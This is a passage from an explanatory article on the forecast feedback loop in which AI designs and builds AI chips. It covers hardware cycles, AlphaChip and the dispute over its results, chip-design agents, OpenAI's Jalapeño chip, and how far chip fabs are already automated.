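# Robotic chip factories and the feedback loop of AI building AI hardware

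## How AI chips are made and what the feedback loop is

In the predicted AI hardware feedback loop, AI systems and robots take over designing and making AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. More and better chips would make stronger AI possible, the stronger AI would design and build the next chips, and each round would go faster than the one before. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) described the physical half of this loop as a scenario in which people make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots then run the whole supply chain, from digging minerals to driving trucks to staffing factories, and build more robots, which build chip factories and data centres. Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, gave no date, saying only that robots able to build other robots "aren't that far off".

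The underlying argument dates back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good, a British mathematician, called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Later quotations often drop that condition. Good also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built before the year 2000.

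*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) brought chips into the discussion with a scenario in which the intelligence explosion never happens. In that scenario, computer hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because people have failed to automate the design work needed for further improvement.

Both writers were concerned with design, but someone still has to turn a chip design into working hardware, and Good's argument does not cover how long that takes. A new training algorithm can be put to use soon after someone thinks of it, while a new chip takes years. Most of the disagreement about the hardware loop is about what takes up that time.

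### From design file to data centre

Chip designers write code that describes what a processor should do, and software turns that code into a layout of transistors and wires. Much of the effort goes into verification, which means checking that the layout will behave as intended before anyone pays to make it. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, designs its processors but owns no fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers). Google and Microsoft also design AI chips.

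Tape-out is when the designer sends the finished layout to the manufacturer. A recent example is Rubin, the Nvidia platform that went on sale in 2026. Wccftech's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Confirms Rubin, the Firm’s ‘Most Advanced’ AI Architecture* reports that Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had taped out six new chips and that all six were in the fabs of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. The next step is making photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip and work somewhat like stencils.

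Then the fab makes the chips, many at a time, on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Machines lay a film of material on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive layer and project the mask's pattern onto it. Other machines etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. The cycle repeats layer by layer, through hundreds of steps. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines for it. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as the foundries that make its wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its suppliers of memory, which is also made in fabs.

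Electrical tests identify the working chips on a finished wafer (their share is the yield), and a saw cuts the wafer into separate dies. Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies and stacks of memory into one component. Nvidia uses TSMC's CoWoS technique, which places them side by side on a shared base with very fine wiring. After more testing, contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet carry out final assembly, which puts the components on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks. At the data centre, crews connect the racks to each other and to power, networking and liquid cooling.

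No single company does all of this, and Nvidia contracts out every manufacturing step. A robotic chip factory that did every step would therefore replace specialised plants owned by different firms in several countries, each with its own machines and trade secrets.

### What "assemble" means

Machines form a chip's transistors together, across the whole wafer, by depositing films and etching them into shape. A modern AI chip has many billions of transistors, far too small for any gripper to place one by one. Robots in fabs carry wafers from one machine to the next rather than assembling the chips themselves.

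In the chip industry, "assembly" usually means mounting finished dies in packages, but it can also mean putting together boards and servers. Nvidia's annual report lists it separately from wafer fabrication among the phases of manufacturing. Robotic assembly in the everyday sense, where machines pick up, place and fasten parts, begins at this stage. A robot that builds AI servers very well would therefore be a real advance in the last part of production, but it would not change the months of wafer processing.

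### The hardware cycle and the release interval

The hardware cycle is the time from the start of a chip's design to its volume use in data centres. In *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ishimaru estimates that a dedicated chip takes about three years from concept design to product shipment, including nearly six months of wafer manufacture. Ishimaru works for Rapidus, a Japanese company that promotes itself on faster production, and so has some reason to make the usual schedule look slow. But the estimate is consistent with what Nvidia has disclosed about Rubin.

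Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s ‘Revolutionary’ Rubin AI Chips Enter Full Production Well Ahead of Schedule* reports that Nvidia said in January 2026 that development of Rubin had begun three years earlier, alongside that of Blackwell, the previous generation. Nvidia announced "full production" at that time, but the first production shipments came in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. They brought in nearly $20 billion, a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). In November, the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈* reported industry talk that a shortage of the newest memory had delayed the real volume ramp from the end of 2026 to the first half of 2027. Nvidia calls Rubin the fastest rollout in its history. If the Taiwanese report is right, Rubin's hardware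 cycle, from the start of development to the volume ramp, is a little over four years.

A chip that also needs a new manufacturing process takes even longer. C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, told analysts in January that preparing to use an advanced process takes two to three years before a customer can design a product on it, and ramping up production takes another one to two (TSMC, 2026). He was explaining why rivals would not catch up soon, so these estimates also come from an interested party.

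The release interval is the time between one chip generation and the next. Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA Accelerates GPU, CPU, & AI Platform Roadmap* that Nvidia had shortened this interval from about two years to one. GIXtools' *Nvidia details its GPU, CPU, and system roadmap* lists Blackwell Ultra for 2025, Rubin for 2026, Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. The two Ultra chips are upgrades of the architectures before them, so a wholly new architecture still arrives only every second year.

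Yearly releases are compatible with three-year designs because the designs overlap. Take a firm that needs exactly three years for every chip and starts a new one each January:

| Chip | Design begins | Volume use begins |
|---|---|---|
| A | January 2027 | January 2030 |
| B | January 2028 | January 2031 |
| C | January 2029 | January 2032 |
| D | January 2030 | January 2033 |

From 2030 on, customers get a new chip every year, though each takes at least three years. The firm always has three designs under way, the number given by dividing the hardware cycle by the release interval. To release a chip every six months, it would need six designs in parallel and roughly twice the engineers, and chip A would arrive no sooner.

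The speed of the feedback loop depends mostly on the cycle. Chip D is the first design whose engineers can use AI running on chip A from their first day. That AI may also help finish B and C, but by January 2030 the main decisions about both are probably fixed. So one full loop takes about three years in this example, even though a new product appears every year. A company with plenty of AI engineers could quite easily shorten its release interval without shortening the cycle.

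### Three loops

Making chips is only one way AI can improve AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops by what the AI improves.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and training methods that produce better AI. The main delay is training a new model, which Forethought puts at about three months. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that each chip does more while the number of factories stays the same. The delay is many months, because fabs have to adopt the new technology and then print a stock of new chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more fabs and so make more chips. Forethought's central example includes mining and transporting the raw materials. This loop has the longest delay because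 it requires new fabs. Asked about a rival project, Wei said in remarks quoted by SemiWiki that a fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", before production can ramp up.

Forethought expects automation to reach the loops in that same order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own engineers doing it. Forethought also defines chip research as virtual, but the work is more varied, and checking an idea often takes a physical experiment. Much of the knowledge also passes from master to apprentice inside firms that do not build AI. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced more slowly. Forethought considers this order likely, not certain, and parts of the later loops could well start early.

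A robotic factory is part of the chip production loop. It has only a minor effect on the chip technology loop, by giving designers test results sooner. Elon Musk's Terafab project is an attempt at both loops. Fortune (2026) reports that the plan starts with a fab in Austin, Texas, equipped to make and test any kind of chip, and aims to eventually support a terawatt of computing. Built In's *What Is Elon Musk's Terafab Project?* reports that Musk also expects "an incredibly fast recursive loop" for improving designs, because design, mask-making, fabrication, packaging and testing would all be in one place. In that loop, technicians would change the masks in response to test results, which could shorten the hardware cycle without any AI. Fortune adds that Musk has no background in chip production and a history of missed timelines.

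Another feedback loop is financial. Todd's *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how AI chips earn revenue that pays for more chips, which run more and better AI and so earn more revenue. This loop can operate while people still do the manufacturing, and to some extent it already does. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 110 percent higher than a year earlier. Rapid growth in chip output therefore does not by itself show that AI has begun to build its own hardware.

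### Three claims that need separate evidence

The forecast combines three claims: machines can do the work, using them produces more hardware or produces it sooner, and this gain leads to further gains. Each claim can be true even if the next is false.

Automating a production step gets servers out sooner only if that step is the bottleneck, and the bottleneck changes over time. If a robot takes over mounting a processor on a board, but the board then waits two weeks for memory, the server ships on the same day as before. In January 2026 Wei said that cloud companies had told TSMC its silicon was their bottleneck, and that they had planned their power years ahead. By November the complaint in Taiwan was about memory. Wei also credited AI with productivity gains of one or two percent in TSMC's own fabs. Such gains increase output but do not necessarily mean that any given chip is finished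 earlier.

Hardware can also be deployed sooner without new automation. In October 2026 Nvidia announced a data-centre design that comes in containers, with the cabling, piping and testing already done at the plant. The company expects this to cut deployment at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days. It attributes the saving not to robots but to doing the work in a factory while another crew prepares the site. The estimate is the seller's own, for units due in early 2027, and some of the time saved on site is presumably now spent in the factory.

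The feedback loop reinforces itself only if the AI running on new chips makes the next hardware cycle even shorter, or the next improvement in chips larger, and keeps doing so as the easy improvements run out. If automation cut the cycle from four years to two and then did nothing further, new chips would arrive twice as fast as before, but at a steady rate. Forethought acknowledges that full automation might bring an initial speed-up, after which progress slows because the loop is too weak to sustain it. By its own very rough estimates, which leave out regulation and conflict, the chip production loop is the most likely of the three to keep accelerating once fully automated, although it is also the slowest to start.

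## AI systems that design chips

Chip design starts with architecture, where engineers decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory sits next to them and how data moves between the two. They then write the logic as code in a hardware description language, which specifies what each part of the circuit does at each clock tick. For verification, other engineers write programs that feed inputs to a simulation of the chip and compare the outputs with the specification. Synthesis software turns the code into a netlist, a list of components and the connections between them. In physical layout, engineers and software decide where each component goes and how the wires run. Sign-off, the final round of checks before tape-out, covers timing, power use and the manufacturer's geometric rules. If the wires don't fit or a signal arrives too late, engineers have to redo earlier steps.

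Verification usually takes the most engineer time on a large chip, but layout is slow too. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) estimate that experts need several weeks to lay out each of the dozens of blocks in a modern chip. Software has handled synthesis and wire routing for decades, so the time AI can save is mostly the time people spend guiding the tools and fixing the results.

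### How AlphaChip lays out a block

"Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning", a 2020 paper by Google researchers, introduced the system that Google now calls AlphaChip. The researchers wanted a shorter design cycle because a chip that takes years to design has to suit AI models that do not exist yet. They expected AI itself to shorten the cycle.

A block of a chip contains macros, which are large ready-made parts such as memory arrays, and standard cells, which are small logic gates that can number in the millions. The layout problem is to position all of them inside a fixed rectangle. Connected parts should be close together, since long wires slow signals and use more power, but parts packed too tightly leave no room for the wires.

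AlphaChip treats chip layout as a game. Google trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. The software divides the layout area into a grid, on average about 30 cells on a side, and sorts the macros from largest to smallest. At each turn, the network receives a description of the netlist, the macros already on the grid and the next macro, and picks a grid cell for that macro from those that aren't already too full. After the last macro is placed, a simpler method groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and places them by treating the connections between them as springs. The network gets its score only after this step.

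Ideally the score would be the power, speed and area of the finished block. But commercial design tools take many hours, sometimes more than a day, to work those out for a single layout, and training requires hundreds of thousands of layouts. Google therefore used a quick substitute, a weighted sum of estimated wire length and congestion, with a minus sign in front so that shorter and less crowded wiring scores higher. For each group of connected pins, the estimated length is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that encloses them:

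length = (largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)

For example, three pins at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 5) span 3 units horizontally and 4 vertically, which gives 3 + 4 = 7. Congestion is the average wire traffic in the most crowded tenth of the grid cells. The score does not include power or timing, and Google's researchers relied on shorter wires to improve both.

The network receives a score only at the end, so it needs many attempts to learn which moves helped. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes this weakness as low sample efficiency. Pre-training the network on other blocks before it starts on a new one reduces the problem. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report that on Ariane, an open-source processor, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to come close to what a pre-trained one produced in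 6.

Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its AI chip, the TPU (tensor processing unit). Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, taped out in August 2020, 15 in the v5p in September 2021 and 25 in Trillium in October 2022. Google also used seven in Axion, a general-purpose data-centre processor. Google DeepMind reports in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* that the wires in these TPU layouts were shorter on average than in layouts by Google's own engineers, and that the chip designer MediaTek has extended the method for its own products. Google says that AlphaChip sped up the TPU design cycle. It has published wire lengths and numbers of blocks, but not how many months or engineer hours were saved.

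### The dispute over AlphaChip

Chip-layout specialists doubted Google's AlphaChip results from early on. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) argued that Google's comparisons were unfair. Google had claimed that AlphaChip produced a layout in under six hours, but this figure left out pre-training time and covered only the macros, while rival tools place every component. Google gave results for five of its own blocks but did not release the blocks or describe the skill or effort of the human designers whose work it used for comparison.

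Markov also thought the method itself was weak. AlphaChip places macros one by one, which is among the simplest approaches, and it cannot go back and move an early macro that turns out to be in the way. Simulated annealing, an algorithm from the 1980s, instead keeps shifting and swapping macros, and sometimes accepts a worse layout to escape a dead end. Markov relied on two evaluations in which annealing did better than Google's method, one by a second team inside Google and one by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego.

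Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team had not run the method properly. They said the team had skipped pre-training, which they compared to testing a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. They also said it had used 26 processes to collect training data where Google used 512, had stopped training too early, and had tested on older manufacturing technologies. They pointed out that Markov had not disclosed that he co-wrote the evaluation from inside Google, and that he worked at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. The San Diego team also has a stake, because Kahng was the senior author of RePlAce, the academic layout tool that Google claimed to have beaten. *Nature*, which had published the AlphaChip paper in 2021, investigated it and let it stand with an addendum. Markov thinks the addendum resolved none of the main concerns.

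Goldie and colleagues offer their own evidence, a blind test from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by final quality, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip came first most often, followed by human experts and then two leading commercial tools. It beat one tool by 13 blocks to 4 and the other by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. The test was better designed than most of the published comparisons, but licence terms kept Google from naming the tools, and nobody outside Google has the blocks.

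Cheng and colleagues then repeated their work with most of the objections met. For the late-2025 version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, they started from the pre-trained model that Google had released in 2024, trained for twice as long as Google recommends and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. They still used fewer data-collecting processes than Google, 256, because Google's own publications indicate that a larger number only saves time. Annealing got a better score than AlphaChip in six of nine cases, on the very measure AlphaChip trains to improve, although AlphaChip had the better timing in six of the nine. On the larger designs, human experts beat it in five cases out of six. The results for one of these, a four-core processor in 45-nanometre technology, were as follows:

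| Layout by | Wire length (m) | Power (mW) | Total timing shortfall (ns) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 | 64 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 | 11 hours |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 | 20 minutes |
| Human experts | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 | under 12 hours |

The timing shortfall is the total lateness of signals, so lower is better in every column. The team also checked whether AlphaChip's substitute score predicts the quality of the finished chip. Across 30 layouts of one processor, the score's rank correlation was 0.32 with power and at most 0.09 with either timing measure, where 1 is perfect agreement. Google's researchers had already responded to an earlier version of this point by saying that weak correlation is common in machine learning, and that language models also train on a noisy substitute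 for what people want from them.

Patrick Madden, another specialist in chip layout, asked in an interview with Communications of the ACM why Google did not simply run AlphaChip on the public benchmarks. Google says it has reported results on Ariane and on a set of 2015 contest designs, but Markov says those contest designs have only a handful of macros each.

The evidence from public designs is against AlphaChip. Google's TPU blocks may be different, and Google's engineers found the layouts good enough to manufacture, after what Goldie and colleagues describe as a long effort to win their trust. But that doesn't show that another tool would have done worse. The dispute probably matters less for the hardware loop than its intensity suggests. Even by Google's account, AlphaChip replaces weeks of work on one step, and engineers work on different blocks at the same time, so the weeks saved on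 each block don't add up to years saved on the chip.

### Agents that write and check the logic

AlphaChip is a neural network trained for a single step of chip design. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI in electronic design automation (chip-design software), distinguishes such solvers from agents, in which a language model plans the work, writes the code and operates the ordinary design tools. Agents can in principle handle the whole design process, including verification, which takes more of engineers' time.

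In late 2025 some of these systems still depended on frequent human help. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) described an agent that split a processor into parts, wrote the logic and tests for each and ran them, while an engineer helped mainly with debugging and synthesis. The agent produced two simple processors, using about a million tokens (word fragments read or written by the model) for each. One ran on a reprogrammable chip.

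By March 2026 the start-up Verkor had an agent that needed no such help. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026, *Design Conductor*) gave it a 219-word description of a processor based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. In 12 hours it wrote the logic, built the tests, fixed the bugs and produced several versions of a layout ready for tape-out. The design meets its timing requirements at 1.48 GHz, and its benchmark score is about that of a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011. These figures are for a layout file, not a manufactured chip. The processor is also tiny, a square 70 micrometres on a side. Many AI processors are the largest size that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure, which is more than 100,000 times the area.

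Verkor's agent later took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models, according to a follow-up cited in *CHIA* (2026), which presents an open-source framework for this kind of research. Other groups have tried different kinds of circuit. *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026) applies agents to an out-of-order processor core, a more complicated type that rearranges instructions to keep its units busy. *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter* (2026) takes a small analog circuit from its basic structure to a layout. All of these are demonstrations, and none compares the engineer time needed to design a commercial AI chip with and without agents.

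Reliable checking is likely to be the main difficulty in going from demonstrations to products. A language model that misreads a specification can write the same error into both the circuit and the test, and the circuit will then pass. *A3D* (2026), a system for designing accelerators, lists hallucination and "laziness" among the known faults of language models, and pairs each specialist agent with a second agent that sends the work back until it is correct. The filter project has separate agents for sign-off and layout review, but all its agents run on the same model, Claude Opus 5, and could miss the same errors. Conventional design software catches many errors without relying on a model, but it cannot tell whether the model understood the specification.

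Two AlphaChip researchers, Goldie and Mirhoseini, have founded a start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, whose stated aim is to have AI design the chips that AI runs on. Established vendors are also selling design agents. Rapidus, the Japanese manufacturer, is adding an agent system from Cadence to its design service. *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, by the analyst firm Futurum, reports that the companies are aiming to make design up to twice as fast, but Futurum calls this claim unproven.

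### AI-designed circuits in AI chips

Google has gone further than these demonstrations by putting a circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve, a language-model system, into a real AI chip. AlphaEvolve searches for better programs by a kind of artificial evolution. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each candidate. A language model proposes changes, the evaluator tests and ranks the results, and the best correct programs go into a database that the model draws on for its next proposals. This method suits chip design because a small circuit can be written as code, and software can check whether the new version does the same job as the old one.

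In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, says that the system proposed a circuit so "counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. Google DeepMind also says its engineers now use AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design. The announcement gives no figures for the area or power the circuit saves, or for its share of the chip. It reports that on a different task, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for deciding what to discard from a cache, a small, fast memory. Earlier work on this had taken people months. The time saving is large, but it comes from one problem with an unusually clear measure of success.

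OpenAI has used its own models on its first chip, Jalapeño, which it developed with the chip company Broadcom to run language models. OpenAI (2026) reports that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of this kind. (The announcement's summary reads "from design to production", but the main text specifies tape-out.) Richard Ho, who leads the hardware programme, co-wrote the original AlphaChip paper.

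Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says designing such a chip from scratch usually takes one and a half to two years. By that comparison, OpenAI saved roughly 9 to 15 months, but it is unclear how much of that was due to AI. OpenAI says only that its models sped up "parts" of the design and optimisation, and it also credits Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between its own software and hardware teams. Tom's Hardware adds that Broadcom reuses a lot of logic from one customer's chip to the next, which shortens design with or without AI.

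Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the models found "massive area reductions" in components that people had already optimised. Engineers would usually have found the same improvements, he said, but weeks or months later. He gave no figure for the area saved. Shrinking a component leaves room for more arithmetic units or lets more chips fit on a wafer, but a large cut to one component may reduce the area of the whole chip only slightly.

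Jalapeño is the closest thing so far to the loop that Good and Vinge imagined, because a lab's models helped design the hardware for its later models. Engineers remained in charge, and the announced time is the calendar time of the whole team. A second chip of similar difficulty from the same partners would be a useful test. If it took clearly less time than Jalapeño, with better models and little more reuse, AI would be a more likely explanation for the speed.

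### Simulating the manufacturing process

AI and faster computing can also help with research into new manufacturing processes. Much of this research involves simulation. In computational lithography, for example, software determines the shapes to put on a photomask. Chip features are so small that light blurs and distorts the pattern on its way to the wafer, so the software alters the mask's pattern to compensate. Calculating these corrections for a whole chip takes a huge amount of computation.

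Google DeepMind reports that the chip-manufacturing company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to rewrite its lithography software, which now runs several times as fast and can handle much larger simulations. Nvidia has claimed a larger speedup from running lithography software on its own processors, saying in 2023 that cuLitho could process overnight a photomask that used to take two weeks. It has also promoted faster simulation of new materials and of the plasmas that fabs use for etching. Much of the gain in lithography comes from moving existing calculations onto GPUs rather than from AI, but this still means using AI chips to make the next ones.

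All these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results, and they apply to single computations. If a mask calculation takes two weeks out of a two-year project, making it 40 times faster saves less than two weeks. The indirect gain may be larger, because researchers who can run many more simulations might choose their physical experiments better and need fewer of them, but none of the announcements includes a measurement of this gain. Developing a process still involves sending wafers through real machines, measuring the results and adjusting the settings.

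### What happens after the design is finished

After nine months, OpenAI had a Jalapeño design ready to manufacture, but still had to wait for masks and wafers. In June 2026, it had engineering samples running AI models in the lab at the intended speed and power, and was still measuring their final performance. It planned the first deployment for the end of the year.

Tests on real silicon can reveal faults that simulation missed, such as a signal that fails only at certain temperatures. If a fault is serious, designers have to change the layout and some or all of the masks, then wait for new wafers. Better verification by AI could make these repeats rarer, and avoiding one might save more time than finishing the layout weeks sooner. But engineers still need the first samples to know that the design works.

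Once a sample works, the fab still has to raise the yield until production is profitable. According to Futurum, this took three to six months after tape-out on older processes and now takes about a year on advanced ones, where chips are larger and denser. Rapidus hopes to return to three to six months by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches, so that engineers can adjust the process after each wafer. A faster design agent would not bring about this change in manufacturing.

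Designers using a new manufacturing process also have to wait for silicon before they can design a chip. They work from a process design kit, a set of files that describes how the transistors and wires in a particular process behave. Rapidus has finished building its fab and is now running test wafers to collect the data for its kit. Until the kit is ready, an AI agent that can design a processor in 12 hours has no reliable data on the transistors it would use.

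## How automated chip fabs already are

When the masks for a new chip are ready, production starts in a plant where machines already do almost all the wafer handling and processing. In the newest fabs of Intel, Samsung and TSMC, people are barely present in the cleanroom, the filtered hall that houses the production machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*. Keeping people out saves wages, among other reasons for doing it, and reduces contamination. People shed skin flakes and clothing fibres, and a particle far smaller than either can ruin a chip. Part of the robotic chip factory described in forecasts has existed for about two decades. The work left for new robots is mostly around the machines rather than in moving or processing wafers, and much of it is repair.

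### One carrier's route through the fab

Wafers travel in a sealed plastic box called a FOUP (front-opening unified pod). A standard one holds 25 wafers, each 300 millimetres across. Small vehicles hanging from ceiling rails carry the boxes above the production machines, which engineers call tools. To collect a box, a vehicle stops above it, lowers a gripper on belts and lifts the box by a flange on its top. A large fab has hundreds of these vehicles.

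At the next tool, the vehicle and the tool exchange signals so that one carrier doesn't land on another. The vehicle then lowers the carrier onto a load port, a shelf on the tool's front. The port clamps the carrier and opens its door directly into the tool, which keeps the wafers out of the room's air. Inside, a robot arm slides a thin blade under one wafer and moves the wafer to a turntable. A sensor there finds a small notch in the wafer's edge, and the turntable rotates the wafer to the correct angle.

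Many steps take place in a vacuum. For these, the arm puts the wafer in a load lock, a small chamber with a door on each side. Pumps remove the air, the inner door opens, and a second arm carries the wafer to one of several process chambers. The wafer comes back the same way. When all 25 wafers are back in the box, the port closes it and the transport software sends a vehicle.

Some carriers then go to a measurement tool, which checks things like the thickness of a film, the width of the lines or how accurately a new layer lines up with the one below. Measuring takes time and adds nothing to the chip, so fabs usually measure a sample of the wafers and estimate the rest.

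The manufacturing execution system, the software that coordinates production, stores each carrier's route, which lists a type of tool and a recipe for every step. When one step ends, the system looks up the next, and dispatching software chooses which tool to use and when. Scheduling is harder than on a car assembly line because wafers return to the same kinds of tools for layer after layer. A carrier on its tenth layer may need the same lithography machine at the same time as one on its fortieth.

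Suppose a furnace comes free while two carriers are waiting. The first is further behind schedule, but the second has just been through a cleaning bath and has to enter the furnace within two hours, before too much oxide grows on the bare silicon. The software would normally send the second carrier first. It might also wait a few minutes for more carriers, because a furnace can process several at once and a half-empty run wastes capacity.

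Fabs did all this with fixed rules and conventional optimisation long before language models. Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT company, has spent 25 years building such systems for makers of chips, batteries and other goods. It has equipped more than 1,000 production lines at Samsung companies, according to *삼성SDS, 제조 자동화 넘어 '로봇 통합운영' 사업 본격화* (조, 2026). A company vice president said that some of these lines are highly automated, but that people still do some jobs by hand.

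### How a recipe changes from one run to the next

A recipe is the list of settings for a step, such as gas flow, pressure, power and time. Even with the same settings, the results slowly drift because residue builds up on the chamber walls and parts wear out. Fabs compensate with run-to-run control, in which software uses the measurements from one run to adjust the recipe for the next.

A simple version for etching assumes that

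depth = rate × time + offset

The rate is known from earlier tests. The offset stands for everything that has changed in the chamber since then, and the software has to estimate it. After each run it calculates

new offset estimate = λ × (measured depth − rate × time) + (1 − λ) × old offset estimate

next etch time = (target depth − new offset estimate) ÷ rate

The weight λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest measurement counts against the earlier ones. Take a target depth of 100 nanometres, a rate of 2 nanometres per second, λ = 0.5 and a first offset estimate of zero. If the chamber has changed so that the true offset is −4 nanometres, the runs go as follows:

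| Run | Etch time (s) | Measured depth (nm) | New offset estimate (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 96 | −2 |
| 2 | 51 | 98 | −3 |
| 3 | 51.5 | 99 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 51.75 | 99.5 | −3.75 |

With λ = 1, the second run would have hit the target. But real measurements contain random error, and a controller with λ = 1 would change the recipe in response to all of it. A low λ filters out most of the noise but reacts slowly to real changes. If the offset grows by a fixed amount d each run, the depth settles at d/λ short of the target. For example, if a chamber loses 0.1 nanometres of depth per run and λ = 0.5, the depth ends up 0.2 nanometres too shallow.

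Fabs can also adjust a step using measurements made before it. If a film that the etch must remove completely is 2 nanometres thicker than planned, the software adds one second to the etch. Other software monitors the sensors during the run and stops the tool if, for example, the pressure leaves its permitted range.

AI could extend these methods to many more settings and signals at once. Samsung has been developing a "Smart Sensing System" that monitors production in real time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*, the system can already manage how evenly plasma, the electrically charged gas in a chamber, acts across the wafer. Nvidia has also announced a computing centre with Samsung, with more than 50,000 GPUs, for work that includes predicting tool failures and improving processes. These uses are still aims, and Nvidia has a commercial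 interest in promoting them because it is selling the GPUs.

Even the best controller can compensate for a dirty chamber only up to a point, so someone eventually has to open the chamber and clean it.

### What people still do

Preventive maintenance means cleaning, checking and replacing parts on a schedule, before they fail. For an etching tool, technicians let air into the chamber, unbolt the worn parts, wipe off the residue, fit new parts and seals, and pump the air out again. They then check for leaks and run test wafers until the tool gives the right results. The tool makes no chips for customers during this work, and if a seal is badly seated, the technicians may have to repeat most of it.

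A white paper by the industry association SEMI and two Korean semiconductor bodies found that chipmakers still rely heavily on manual work and the experience of individual workers for maintenance. *반도체 업계 "자동화 8년 걸린다…공정 로봇 도입, PM 표준화부터 이뤄져야"*, in the Korean newspaper 아시아경제, reports that toolmakers, chipmakers and contractors each have their own procedures and data systems, and that technicians record much of the work by hand. SEMI asked 79 people at companies including Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix when maintenance would be automated. About half said ten years, and the average answer was 8.23 years.

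The white paper's explanation is a lack of standards. Tools differ so much inside that a robot suited to one may be unable to reach or carry the parts of another. The industry has no common safety test for such robots. Each manufacturer uses a different format for data on how a tool is running and the history of its parts, which makes failures harder to predict. Even delivering spare parts automatically would require standard packaging and labels, and most chip plants still pack and move parts by hand. SEMI publishes industry standards, so its emphasis on them is unsurprising, but the obstacles it lists are specific and plausible.

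Sensor software can stop a tool when the pressure in a chamber goes wrong, but an engineer diagnoses the fault, which might be a leaking seal, a weak pump or a faulty gauge. The engineer compares the readings with earlier ones, guesses the cause and swaps a part to test the guess. Difficult cases often go to technicians from the company that built the tool.

Predicting failures would make this work easier to plan, and a lights-out factory, with no people on the production floor, more or less depends on it. *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) reviews progress across all manufacturing and finds that most lights-out efforts are still pilots or cover a single use. Many plants have software models of their equipment that display sensor data but cannot act on the machine, so someone has to be there to read the display.

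People also install the tools. A new machine arrives in crates, and specialists from the supplier and the chipmaker assemble it, connect it to power, gases, vacuum and exhaust, and adjust it until its wafers match those from the tools already running. People still do some of the carrying, even in modern fabs. *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* (Uko, 2026) mentions unpacking materials and moving them between floors.

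Process engineers choose the recipes, set limits on how far the control software may change them, and investigate when yield drops. Much of this work is analysis at a desk, so AI agents could probably take over a good part of it without robots, although a person or machine would still have to run test wafers to check the conclusions.

### Labour's share of the cost

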